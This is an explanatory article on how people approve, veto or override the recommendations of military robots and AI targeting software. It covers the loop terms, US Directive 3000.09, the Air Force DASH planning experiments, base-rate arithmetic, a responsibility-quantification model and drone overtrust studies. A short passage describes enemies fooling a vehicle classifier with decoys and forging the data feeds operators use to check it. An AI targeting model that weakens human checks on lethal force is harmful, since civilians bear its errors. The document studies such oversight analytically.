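# Human control of military robots that recommend actions: approval, veto and override

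## The operator, the machine and the decision to fire

Military robots are land, air and sea machines that armed forces use to watch, carry loads or shoot where sending a person would be too dangerous or too slow. Related targeting software has no body and sends possible targets to people or weapons elsewhere. A growing number of these systems contain a model trained on examples, such as thousands of pictures of tanks. The model's output is a proposal, such as to follow an object, drive to a location or attack a target. Such a proposal is called a *learned recommendation*, meaning an action or target that comes from a model whose behaviour engineers fitted to data rather than wrote out as rules.

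Some 40 militaries have fielded weapons that fire by themselves since the early 1980s, Michael Horowitz told Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons. They have often followed fixed rules, and the use of trained models is newer. Horowitz gives the example of a munition that flies to an area, runs one camera image after another through a classifier trained on Russian tanks, and attacks when it gets a match.

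The *operator* is the person who directs or supervises the robot or weapon during its use. The *commander* sets the mission and may be many kilometres away and not following events when the shooting starts. An *engagement* is one use of force against one target or group of targets.

### One engagement at a checkpoint

In a hypothetical example of these steps, an army runs a checkpoint on a road that civilians also use. An armed ground robot stands beside the barrier. It is a small tracked vehicle with a camera, a thermal imager and a machine gun. Its onboard software follows every approaching vehicle and marks some as hostile. The operator sits in a nearby bunker with a screen and a radio link to the robot, and can hear the soldiers at the barrier when they shout.

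When a white pickup comes round the bend, the engagement starts with *detection*. The robot's sensors register a moving object, and the software opens a track so that the object keeps the same label from one video frame to the next. *Identification* means working out what the object is and whose it is. Recognising a pickup is easier than telling whether it belongs to an attacker. The model marks this one as an attacker's by putting a red box around it with the word "hostile". Next comes the *decision* whether to use force against this vehicle, with this gun, now, given the law of war, the unit's rules of engagement and the family car thirty metres behind. *Release* is the firing itself. *Assessment* means finding out whether the pickup has stopped, who was in it, and whether to fire again.

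A machine can recommend or act at every one of these steps. The best list of what it may do is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. A weapon can acquire, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition, and the department still counts it as semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the targets. The human may therefore make a single decision, with machine work before and after it. At the checkpoint, an operator who studies the red box has probably not studied the eleven other vehicles that the model left unmarked.

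The operator also has little time. If the red box appears around a pickup 300 metres from the barrier, and the pickup is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), it reaches the barrier in 20 seconds. In that time the operator has to check the identification, decide whether to fire and, if so, fire.

### Accept, veto, override

To *accept* a recommendation is to authorise the action before it happens. The robot fires on the pickup only if the operator presses a key. To *veto* is to stop an action that the system has announced or begun. The operator hits stop while a countdown runs on the screen or the gun is turning. To *override* is to replace the system's command with one's own. The operator might swing the gun to another vehicle, order a warning shot where the model recommended a burst, or fire on a truck that the model marked as harmless.

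Many sources use "override" for both a veto and a true override. In the glossary of Directive 3000.09, for example, the entry for autonomous weapons includes supervised systems that let operators "override operation of the weapon system". In the separate entry for those systems, operators can "intervene and terminate engagements", which is a veto.

Confusing a veto with an override obscures what equipment the operator needs. A veto requires only a stop button, but an override requires aiming controls and a view of the road clear enough to aim by. If the model fails to mark a truck bomb, the operator has no recommendation to accept or veto, so only an override can help.

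### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about these weapons mostly uses another set of terms, which describe the standing arrangement between person and machine. Under *in-the-loop approval*, the system acts only after a person accepts its recommendation. Under *on-the-loop supervision*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Out of the loop* means that the system acts and nobody can step in.

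Approval and supervision lead to different outcomes when the operator is looking the other way. If a checkpoint robot identifies a pickup as a target, it fires if it is only supervised but lets the pickup drive on if it needs approval.

The choice between those two defaults is still open. Bloomberg reporters read a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to their article, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

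Engineers usually trace the idea of grading machines in this way to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, not weapons. They wanted some of the benefits of automation for jobs where no fully autonomous robot existed. Their scale has ten levels, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

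The middle of the scale matters most for weapons. In the condensed wording that later authors usually reprint, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", which is in-the-loop approval. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is on-the-loop supervision. At level 7 it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human". This level is hard to classify because the person can at most prevent the next action.

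In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the original three-page table and argued that the condensed version had lost a good deal. At level 6 of the 1978 table, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but in the condensed version the time is "restricted". Those are very different jobs for an operator, and the second is much closer to the checkpoint. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table has entries for approving an action and for starting one but none for stopping one, a serious gap in a scale that people now use to talk about vetoes.

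The original title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied them to whole systems. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The restriction is worth keeping because one robot can operate at different levels for different steps. The checkpoint robot detects at level 10 (nobody approves a track), identifies at level 4 (it offers one suggestion), and fires at level 5 if the army has set it up that way. Sheridan's later work with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens partly addressed the problem of assigning one level to a whole robot by tying the levels to four types of function: acquisition, analysis, decision and action.

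### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

US policy does without the loop terms. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive contains no requirement for a "human in the loop", and that the drafters left the words out on purpose. The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
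- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators break off an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs these classes with the loop terms. The table below uses that pairing and adds the nearest levels of the 1978 scale.

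| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Nearest level | Class in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-loop approval | No shot | 5 | Semi-autonomous |
| On-the-loop supervision | The system fires | 6, sometimes 7 | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The system fires | 8 to 10 | Autonomous |

The match is rough because a person can be "in the loop" in the primer's sense without approving every shot. A semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator to select the target, but one selection can cover a whole flight of aircraft or a formation of tanks, and the machine may then time the shots. The definition also doesn't require the operator to find the target unaided, so clicking on a red box counts as selecting a target.

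The supervised class has a different weakness, because an operator who can stop an engagement can't necessarily prevent its first round. A ship's crew that stops its gun after a burst at a false radar echo may lose only ammunition. But a first burst at a pickup full of people can do all the damage before the operator intervenes.

People in the field disagree about whether to keep the existing vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service notes that states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the American definitions need an update. Horowitz would drop "in", "on" and "out of the loop" because he thinks they falsely imply that a person oversees the weapon continuously, which is not true even of conventional weapons already in service. His objection is fair for a missile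 in flight but weaker for a robot parked beside a checkpoint with a working radio, where an army can choose between approving each engagement and only watching.

### Three weapons on the scale

*What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card made with Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, uses the AIM-120, or AMRAAM, as its worked example. This air-to-air missile entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, establishes by various means that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the intercept.

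This weapon sits low on the scale for the choice of target, between levels 1 and 4 depending on how much the aircraft's computers suggest, and near level 10 for the final approach. Under the directive, it is semi-autonomous. According to the card, whether there is a human in the loop depends on where one draws the loop, because the pilot decides to launch the missile but no human guides it afterwards.

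The Phalanx is a radar-directed Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls it directly, but when more threats come in than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. Navy ships have used the system against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

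In automatic mode the Phalanx fits the operator-supervised class, at level 6 or 7, depending on whether the crew has time to intervene before a burst. Horowitz finds human judgment at two points, when the commander authorises the system and when the operator turns the switch, both before the gun has picked out a particular target. The operator therefore accepts a mode of operation rather than approving each shot.

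A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Some, such as Israel's Harpy, look for radars. The most similar older weapon is the radar-seeking missile that Horowitz described to Schneider. A pilot fires it toward a place where the pilot believes there is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls it after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school.

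Horowitz calls that missile semi-autonomous because the pilot had a particular radar in mind. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 counts such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the selected target. A munition sent to patrol an area for any radar of a given type counts as autonomous. The Department of Defense does not accept a general class or type of target as a "specific target group", so the machine is considered to make the selection. If the munition has no link back to an operator, it chooses its target at level 10. The two weapons could have almost the same hardware, but they are classified differently because of how much the person knew about the target at launch.

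### What the operator has to know, and when

Up to level 6 of the 1978 scale, a person keeps some formal power over the shot, but that power may not change the outcome. Suppose the white pickup belongs to a farmer and the red box is a mistake. Requiring approval saves him only if the operator has some reason to doubt the mark, from the video, the radio or having waved the same man through yesterday, and recognizes it before pressing the key. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. If an operator accepts every red box, the robot is in effect firing by itself after a short delay.

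A veto requires the same doubt, but delay now endangers the farmer because the robot will fire unless the operator stops it. The operator has to notice what the robot is about to do, decide whether to stop it, and get a stop command to the gun in time. The *veto window* is the time between the moment the operator could first know of the action and the last moment it can be stopped. An override also requires a view of the road that does not come from the model, controls to act on that view, and the authority to use them.

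Sheridan and Verplank predicted in 1978 that as computers replaced some human functions, there would be "greater need and demand" for others. When a weapon recommends its own targets, the question is what a person must still know, and have time to do, for their decision to accept, veto or override a recommendation to change who gets shot.

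## What a learned recommendation tells the operator, and what the operator can add

The red box around the white pickup is the result of a calculation that the operator doesn't see. The camera image enters the model as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The model multiplies and adds those numbers in many layers, using a set of weights. Engineers fitted the weights earlier by running labelled pictures through the model and adjusting them when the output didn't match the label. For each vehicle, the model produces a *score* for "hostile" between 0 and 1, such as 0.83. The software draws a box around any vehicle that scores above a *threshold* someone has set, perhaps 0.7, so an operator who sees only the box can't tell a 0.71 from a 0.99.

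A lower threshold catches more attackers and puts boxes around more farmers. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give a formula for the best place to put it. They are engineers at Tel Aviv University, and the formula comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise:

β* = (1 − P) / P × (cost of firing on a non-target) / (cost of holding fire on a target)

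P is the share of targets among everything the system observes. The result, β*, is the threshold for firing. Firing is worth it only if the evidence is at least β* times as likely when the vehicle is hostile as when it is harmless. If 2 in every 100 vehicles are hostile, and killing a farmer counts as no worse than letting an attacker through, β* is 49. If killing the farmer counts as ten times worse, it is 490. Any threshold therefore implies a weighting of these two errors, even if whoever set it never thought about them, and the operator may weigh them quite differently.

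A *planner* recommends actions instead of labels. It generates candidate sequences of moves, which might specify, for example, which aircraft should carry which weapon along which route. It discards the candidates that break a constraint, scores the rest on factors such as time, fuel and risk, and lists the best. In a learned planner, a trained model generates the candidates or scores them. A factor can't affect the list unless it is used to generate, discard or score candidates.

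### When the score stops matching the road

A score of 0.83 can be read as a probability only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 83% of the vehicles it scores at 0.83 are hostile. Engineers check this with labelled pictures that they did not use in training. They group the pictures by score and count how many in each group show hostile vehicles. An overconfident model might give 0.99 to a group in which only 80% are hostile, and engineers can often correct that by rescaling the scores to fit the counts.

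Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 2% of vehicles are hostile, a model that gives every vehicle a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish hostile vehicles from the rest.

The weights and the rescaling both depend on the examples that the engineers had. Accuracy usually falls when the conditions of use differ from those examples, a problem called *distribution shift*. The model learns whatever features separate the labelled pictures, including ones that have nothing to do with hostility. If most of the hostile pickups in the training set were driving on dirt roads, dust may raise the score. The model then does well on test pictures from the same source but marks farmers' pickups as hostile in the dry season. The operator may not be able to tell from the score that this is happening. A model that can only choose between "hostile" and "harmless"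 divides its confidence between the two even when the camera shows a vehicle unlike any in the training set, and the score can still be close to 1.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that a weapon has to convey its confidence, uncertainty and ignorance to the people who use it, and that designers must program suitable behaviour for each. Her example is an armed drone that normally has three ways of confirming a target: its own image classifier, a human operator and separate intelligence. If jamming leaves it with only the classifier, the drone may have to abandon the mission, even though the classifier's score for the target could be as high as before.

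Disguise is harder to deal with than dust because the enemy chooses what the model sees. An enemy who learns that a roof rack raises the score can take the rack off the truck bomb and leave a few old pickups with roof racks as decoys. Good results on test pictures are little evidence of how the model will handle vehicles disguised to fool it.

An enemy can also corrupt the evidence that an operator would use to check a recommendation. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building that is a lawful target when a usually reliable data feed shows people walking in front of it. The enemy has forged the feed to make the soldier hold fire, but by coincidence real civilians are walking there too. The soldier has good reason to believe that civilians are there, but the belief is true only by luck, since the feed would have shown people even if the street had been empty.

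Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's answer to such cases, which is that a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. This is a good test for an operator's check on a red box. An operator who looks again at the video the model scored may well repeat the model's mistake, whereas a soldier at the barrier who recognises the driver would report something else if the driver were a stranger.

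### Faults in rules and faults in weights

People can trace the faults in rule-based automation. Suppose a ship's gun fires at any radar echo within 5 kilometres that is closing faster than 200 metres a second, and it fires at a friendly jet. Investigators can find the rule, see that the jet met both conditions and add a third condition. The crew can also memorise the rule and know when to distrust the gun.

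A trained model has no such line. Douer and Meyer note that neither its developers nor its users may be able to predict all of its behaviour, because its internal structure can be opaque. Engineers can cover parts of the picture and watch how the score changes, which sometimes reveals that the model was reacting to dust. They can then retrain it on more examples. But retraining changes many weights at once, and engineers can find out what else has changed only by testing the model again.

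The advantage of written rules is that people can find a fault in them afterwards and sometimes foresee it. They aren't inherently safer than a trained model, since a wrong rule can also get people killed, and a large set of rules can interact in ways that nobody intended. Many real systems use both, with a trained model that labels objects and written rules that determine the response to each label. An operator who knows the rules of such a system still doesn't know why the model put the pickup in the class the rules apply to.

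### What the software leaves out

By the time the robot requests approval to fire, its software has already selected a pickup from among twelve vehicles. If the software also controls where the robots go, it may have sent the only robot with a loudspeaker to another road. In that case, the operator can approve the shot or let the pickup through, but can't order a warning.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University build on this point in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense. They call the standard assurance that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". In their view, asking a person to approve or veto a specific strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and prioritised the targets in ways that limit the person's choices. They don't want people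 to approve every intermediate step either, since that would lose the speed for which armies buy the software.

One proposal is to write the commander's intent into the software beforehand. A(ƒ) represents the system's behaviour across a range of frequencies. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(ƒ), keeps the slow components and turns the fast ones up or down according to context and acceptable risk. The result, S(ƒ), is what the system actually does.

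The essay describes the problem convincingly but only sketches the remedy. It contains no worked example or trial, and it uses S(ƒ) for realised behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. A more basic difficulty is that an instruction to keep fire away from ambulances protects an ambulance only if the classifier recognises it as one, so intent written into the software is subject to the same errors as the red box.

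Related writing from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the part of the university where both authors work, still lists a mandatory human-in-the-loop mechanism within the same model. With that mechanism, encoded intent would narrow what the software can propose and a person would still check the proposals, which is easier to defend than relying on encoded intent alone.

### The DASH experiments

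The US Air Force has published figures on how fast software generates options and how many of them are workable. In 2025 it ran three short experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and an in-house team wrote the software. The military participants, mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post, worked on simulated problems.

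The official account of the first, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), is by a public affairs writer. It reports that battle managers worked through one scenario with only their usual tools, then similar ones with prototype software that proposed possible, permissible and desirable actions against a given object. Average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel said the machines' errors were on par with human errors. Since the unaided scenario came first, practice could explain part of the gain in speed, though probably not most of it.

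The second experiment, in July, focused on matching weapons to targets. Seven teams took part. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that recommendations took less than ten seconds and included 30 times as many options as people produced alone. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the group that ran the series, gave reporters a more cautious account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the machines produced 10 options in about 8 seconds and the human staff produced 3 in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the machines' options were completely viable. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might propose a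 weapon with an infrared seeker on a cloudy day. This is an example of the planner's blind spot, because the calculation left out cloud. A tired operator could easily approve the mistake, since the weapon is real and suits the target in clear weather.

The speed figures are inconsistent. Eight seconds against sixteen minutes is a factor of 120, or 400 per option, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. The figures may well measure different things, but a reader can learn very little here from "faster" alone.

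Henley's phrase "on par with human performance" is compatible with the general's doubts, because people also make many planning errors. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. A fault that one fix can correct looks more like a faulty rule than faulty learned weights. Henley does not describe how the tools worked internally, so the DASH results apply to planning software in general, and learned planners may do better or worse.

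The volume of output matters for human control because nobody can read 6,000 solutions in an hour, which would leave 0.6 seconds for each. The tools therefore ranked their proposals by the commander's intent and the changing situation, and in practice an operator would work from the top of the list. An airman quoted in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) said that the software explained its ranking in most cases. These explanations help an operator judge the options near the top, but not find a better one far down the list.

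The task in the third experiment, in September, was to produce whole *courses of action*, which are sequences of steps toward the commander's goal with the supporting aircraft, fuel and timing worked out. American, British and Canadian personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software needed less than a minute and the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", while people took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. Later news stories repeated this result more than any other.

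In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons to discount that comparison. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and under pressure people forgot things that the software retained. The company behind the 97% had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form that its tool could use. This took hours of human work, which a planning staff in a war might not have time to do.

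The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Neither Henley's article nor the interview explains who judged the plans, what a plan needed to count as "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. Weather, which had caused problems for the software in July, was included only when staff announced its effects manually.

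The third experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that good software, given clean data and a novel problem, can draft plausible plans much faster than people who are new to that kind of problem. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. A lieutenant who took part told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

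The Air Force continued the series in May 2026, testing several planning functions together. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reported in July that the analysis was still under way but that early trends again pointed to faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later round under a Space Force officer, in which researchers collected data on the crew's workload.

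### How many red boxes are right

The DASH figures measure the share of valid options before anyone picks one. Approval is meant to separate the valid options from the others, and the figures don't measure how well people do that.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass the checkpoint in a month and 20 of them are hostile, a base rate of 2%. The model flags 95% of the hostile vehicles and 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 19 hostile vehicles, misses one, and flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Of its 68 flags, 19 are correct, or 28%.

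The manufacturer could still advertise 95% accuracy, because the model classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. A model that never flagged a vehicle would be 98% accurate.

An operator who reviews the flags may have other evidence, such as radio reports, yesterday's traffic or information from the soldiers at the barrier. The result then depends on how the operator responds to correct flags and to wrong ones.

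| Operator | Hostile vehicles approved | Harmless vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Approves 90% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones | 17.1 | 9.8 | 64% |
| Approves 90% of right flags and 80% of wrong ones | 17.1 | 39.2 | 30% |

The third operator refuses about 12 of the 68 flags each month, but the ones they approve are hardly more reliable than the flags as a whole. The operator probably still feels that they are a real check on the machine, and the number of refusals would look respectable in a report to headquarters.

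Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The system flags 95% of hostile vehicles and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19, making them 19 to 49. The operator's approval multiplies them again, by the approval rate for right flags divided by the approval rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, for the careful operator and 90/80, or about 1.1, for the lax one. An operator who approves the same proportion of right and wrong flags leaves the odds unchanged, whether that proportion is 99% or 40%.

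The 20% in the second row depends on the operator's evidence being independent of the model's. If the operator has only the same grainy video, many of the 49 harmless vehicles will look hostile to the operator too, because they are the ones that looked hostile to the model in that video. Automation bias adds to this, and both effects make the second operator perform more like the third.

The same arithmetic can make a confidence figure misleading. If a model was trained and calibrated on pictures of which half showed hostile vehicles, a score of 0.95 on such pictures means odds of 19 to 1. On a road where the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 49, which is 28% again. The screen would still show 95% unless engineers had corrected for the local base rate, and at a new checkpoint nobody knows that rate very well. If dust also cuts the detection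 rate to 80% and doubles the false-flag rate to 10%, the system makes 16 correct flags and 98 false ones in the month. Only 14% of its flags are then correct, and the screen doesn't show the drop.

Instead of having an operator reject borderline cases, an army could raise the model's threshold for flagging a vehicle. If the scores of harmless and hostile vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width, as in Douer and Meyer's weapon example, a stricter threshold that still caught about 17 of the 20 hostile vehicles would wrongly flag 12 or 13 others. About 58% of flags would be right, close to the careful operator's 64%, without taking any of the operator's time. Rejecting borderline cases is therefore a poor use of an operator. An operator is more useful for adding evidence that the model lacks, which matters most when conditions have changed and the curves no longer describe the traffic.

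### Putting a number on the operator's share

Douer and Meyer built the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, to measure how much of what a system does comes from the person in it. They call this share *causal* responsibility, which is distinct from duties or legal liability, so someone can carry all of the blame for an outcome they barely influenced.

The measure uses *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome X takes each value x with probability p(x), then

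H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system carries out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows everything that happened inside the machine. The model has no internal noise, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

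For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula shrinks to

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where Y is the machine's classification and X is the operator's choice to engage or abort. The share is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the choice. It is 1 if the choice is statistically independent of the machine's output.

If a machine raises an alert half the time and the operator follows it 90% of the time, engaging after nine alerts in ten and after one silence in ten, the operator engages in half of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the machine's output is known, there is still a 10% chance that the operator does the opposite. The entropy of a 90/10 split is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, so the share is 0.47. That seems high for someone who disagrees one time in ten, because entropy rises steeply as soon as an outcome stops being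 certain. At 99% agreement the share is still 0.08.

The weapon example rests on several assumptions:

- The system is stationary and ergodic, so its probabilities stay the same over time and long observation would reveal them.
- The operator is rational and knows how good the machine is.
- Operator and designer attach the same costs to each kind of error. The paper later relaxes this.
- The operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object.
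- Time plays no role.

The authors call this a best case for the use of information. Their results depend mostly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from non-targets) to the operator's. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive, the human share drops below 20%. If it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to 0, because a rational operator does what the machine recommends. The share is 40% to 60% if both are equally good, and 60% to 80% if both are equally poor.

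The share also rises when the operator and designer disagree strongly about the costs of errors. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, a more than tenfold difference between their thresholds raises the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who cares much more about farmers than the designer did has good reason to rely less on the red box, even if the machine is more sensitive.

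Douer and Meyer conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since a person can have the final say and contribute almost nothing. This follows from their model when the machine is much better than people at the task, but it is less certain in the field. They assume that the machine's sensitivity is fixed and known, but distribution shift changes it without notice, and an operator who has rationally learned to defer will keep deferring after the machine's recommendations have gone wrong.

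They also find that in-the-loop approval and on-the-loop supervision can give the same share, because the model leaves out time. In the model the operator always manages to decide, so it makes no difference whether the robot fires if the operator does nothing. An operator at a checkpoint with 20 seconds to decide may run out of time, and then that default matters a great deal.

Another weakness of the formula is that arbitrary disagreement also raises the score. In the 90% case, an operator who disagrees with the machine at random gets 0.47, the same as one who disagrees because of a radio report. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin for every vehicle gets the maximum score of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets 0, because the machine's output still predicts every choice.

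In the invented checkpoint traffic, the share ranks a careful operator above a lax one, but it doesn't distinguish the careful operator from one who approves flags at random. If nobody ever fires on an unflagged vehicle, the careful operator, who approves about 27 of the 68 flags, has a share of 0.37, and the lax one has 0.14. An operator who approves 27 flags at random also has a share of 0.37, though only 28% of those approvals are right, compared with 64% of the careful operator's.

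This objection applies to shares worked out from records of what real operators did, not to the calculated results for weapons, which assume a rational operator who departs from the machine only for a reason. Douer and Meyer want the model to be usable with records of real operators' decisions, and they cite a first empirical analysis in which it predicted how much responsibility people actually take on when they use a system. A high share in such records shows that operators changed what the system did. To find out whether those changes were improvements, an army would also have to establish who was in the vehicles, including those it let through.

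## Accepting: a person approves before the machine acts

In-the-loop approval ensures that a person acts before the robot fires, but the person may not exercise any judgment. An operator who would approve every target the robot marks adds little except a record of who gave approval.

An approval is a real decision if the operator would have refused a bad recommendation that they had a fair chance of recognising. For that, the operator needs:

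- evidence about the target beyond the recommendation itself
- time to weigh it
- authority to refuse
- no penalty for refusing

An operator without separate evidence can only accept the machine's recommendation or guess. Some operators will refuse a few recommendations to show that they are paying attention, but random refusals don't make the remaining approvals more reliable.

An operator can't use evidence that arrives after the deadline for a decision. A soldier at the barrier may know the farmer, but if the pickup is 20 seconds away and the radio exchange takes 25, the operator must decide without the answer. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar problem in the air. A drone's software rapidly gives a busy fighter pilot a list of targets, and in the rush the pilot might overlook the one civilian aircraft on it.

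An operator may still press the key that approves each shot but have no authority to refuse. Suppose a commander at headquarters orders the unit to fire on every vehicle that scores above 0.9. The commander has made the choice by writing the order, before the pickup comes round the bend. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish this from a failing of the operator. They attribute the bad results to decisions higher up the organisation when standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and better training for operators wouldn't fix those decisions.

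Penalties for refusing are harder to spot because they can exist without a written rule. The log will show that the operator ignored a warning if they refuse and the pickup turns out to carry a bomb, but that they followed the system if they approve and kill a farmer. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which ought to make refusing easier. But a unit can easily outweigh that tendency by setting a daily quota of approved targets, or by asking operators to explain only their refusals.

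### Automation bias and its opposite

Operators who have all of this may still be prone to automation bias, which takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by firing on the farmer because of the red box. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, for example by letting a truck bomb through because it has no box.

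Approval is designed to catch errors of commission rather than omission, because the operator receives no request about a vehicle the machine has not marked. But an approval can also involve an error of omission, if the operator accepts a target partly because the screen does not warn that the intelligence behind it is out of date.

Following a machine can be rational. The operator in Douer and Meyer's model gets better results by deferring to a much more sensitive machine. But a machine's good record makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An army that improves its model will have fewer wrong flags, but its operators may approve a larger share of those that remain.

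People can also reject advice they should have taken, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### The drone experiments

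Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people would follow bad advice about using lethal force. Each participant was in charge of a simulated armed drone that flew itself to 12 destinations. At each one, eight grey aerial pictures of buildings appeared one after another for 650 milliseconds each, with no gap. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted.

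The participant said which symbol had appeared in the picture and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, the participant either fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot's opinions were worthless because the researchers had programmed it to contradict the participant in half the trials, regardless of who was right. It introduced itself as able to process this kind of image but fallible, and told participants that the final decisions were theirs. The researchers didn't tell participants after a trial whether they had been correct. Before the trials, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at all wouldn't protect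 anyone.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
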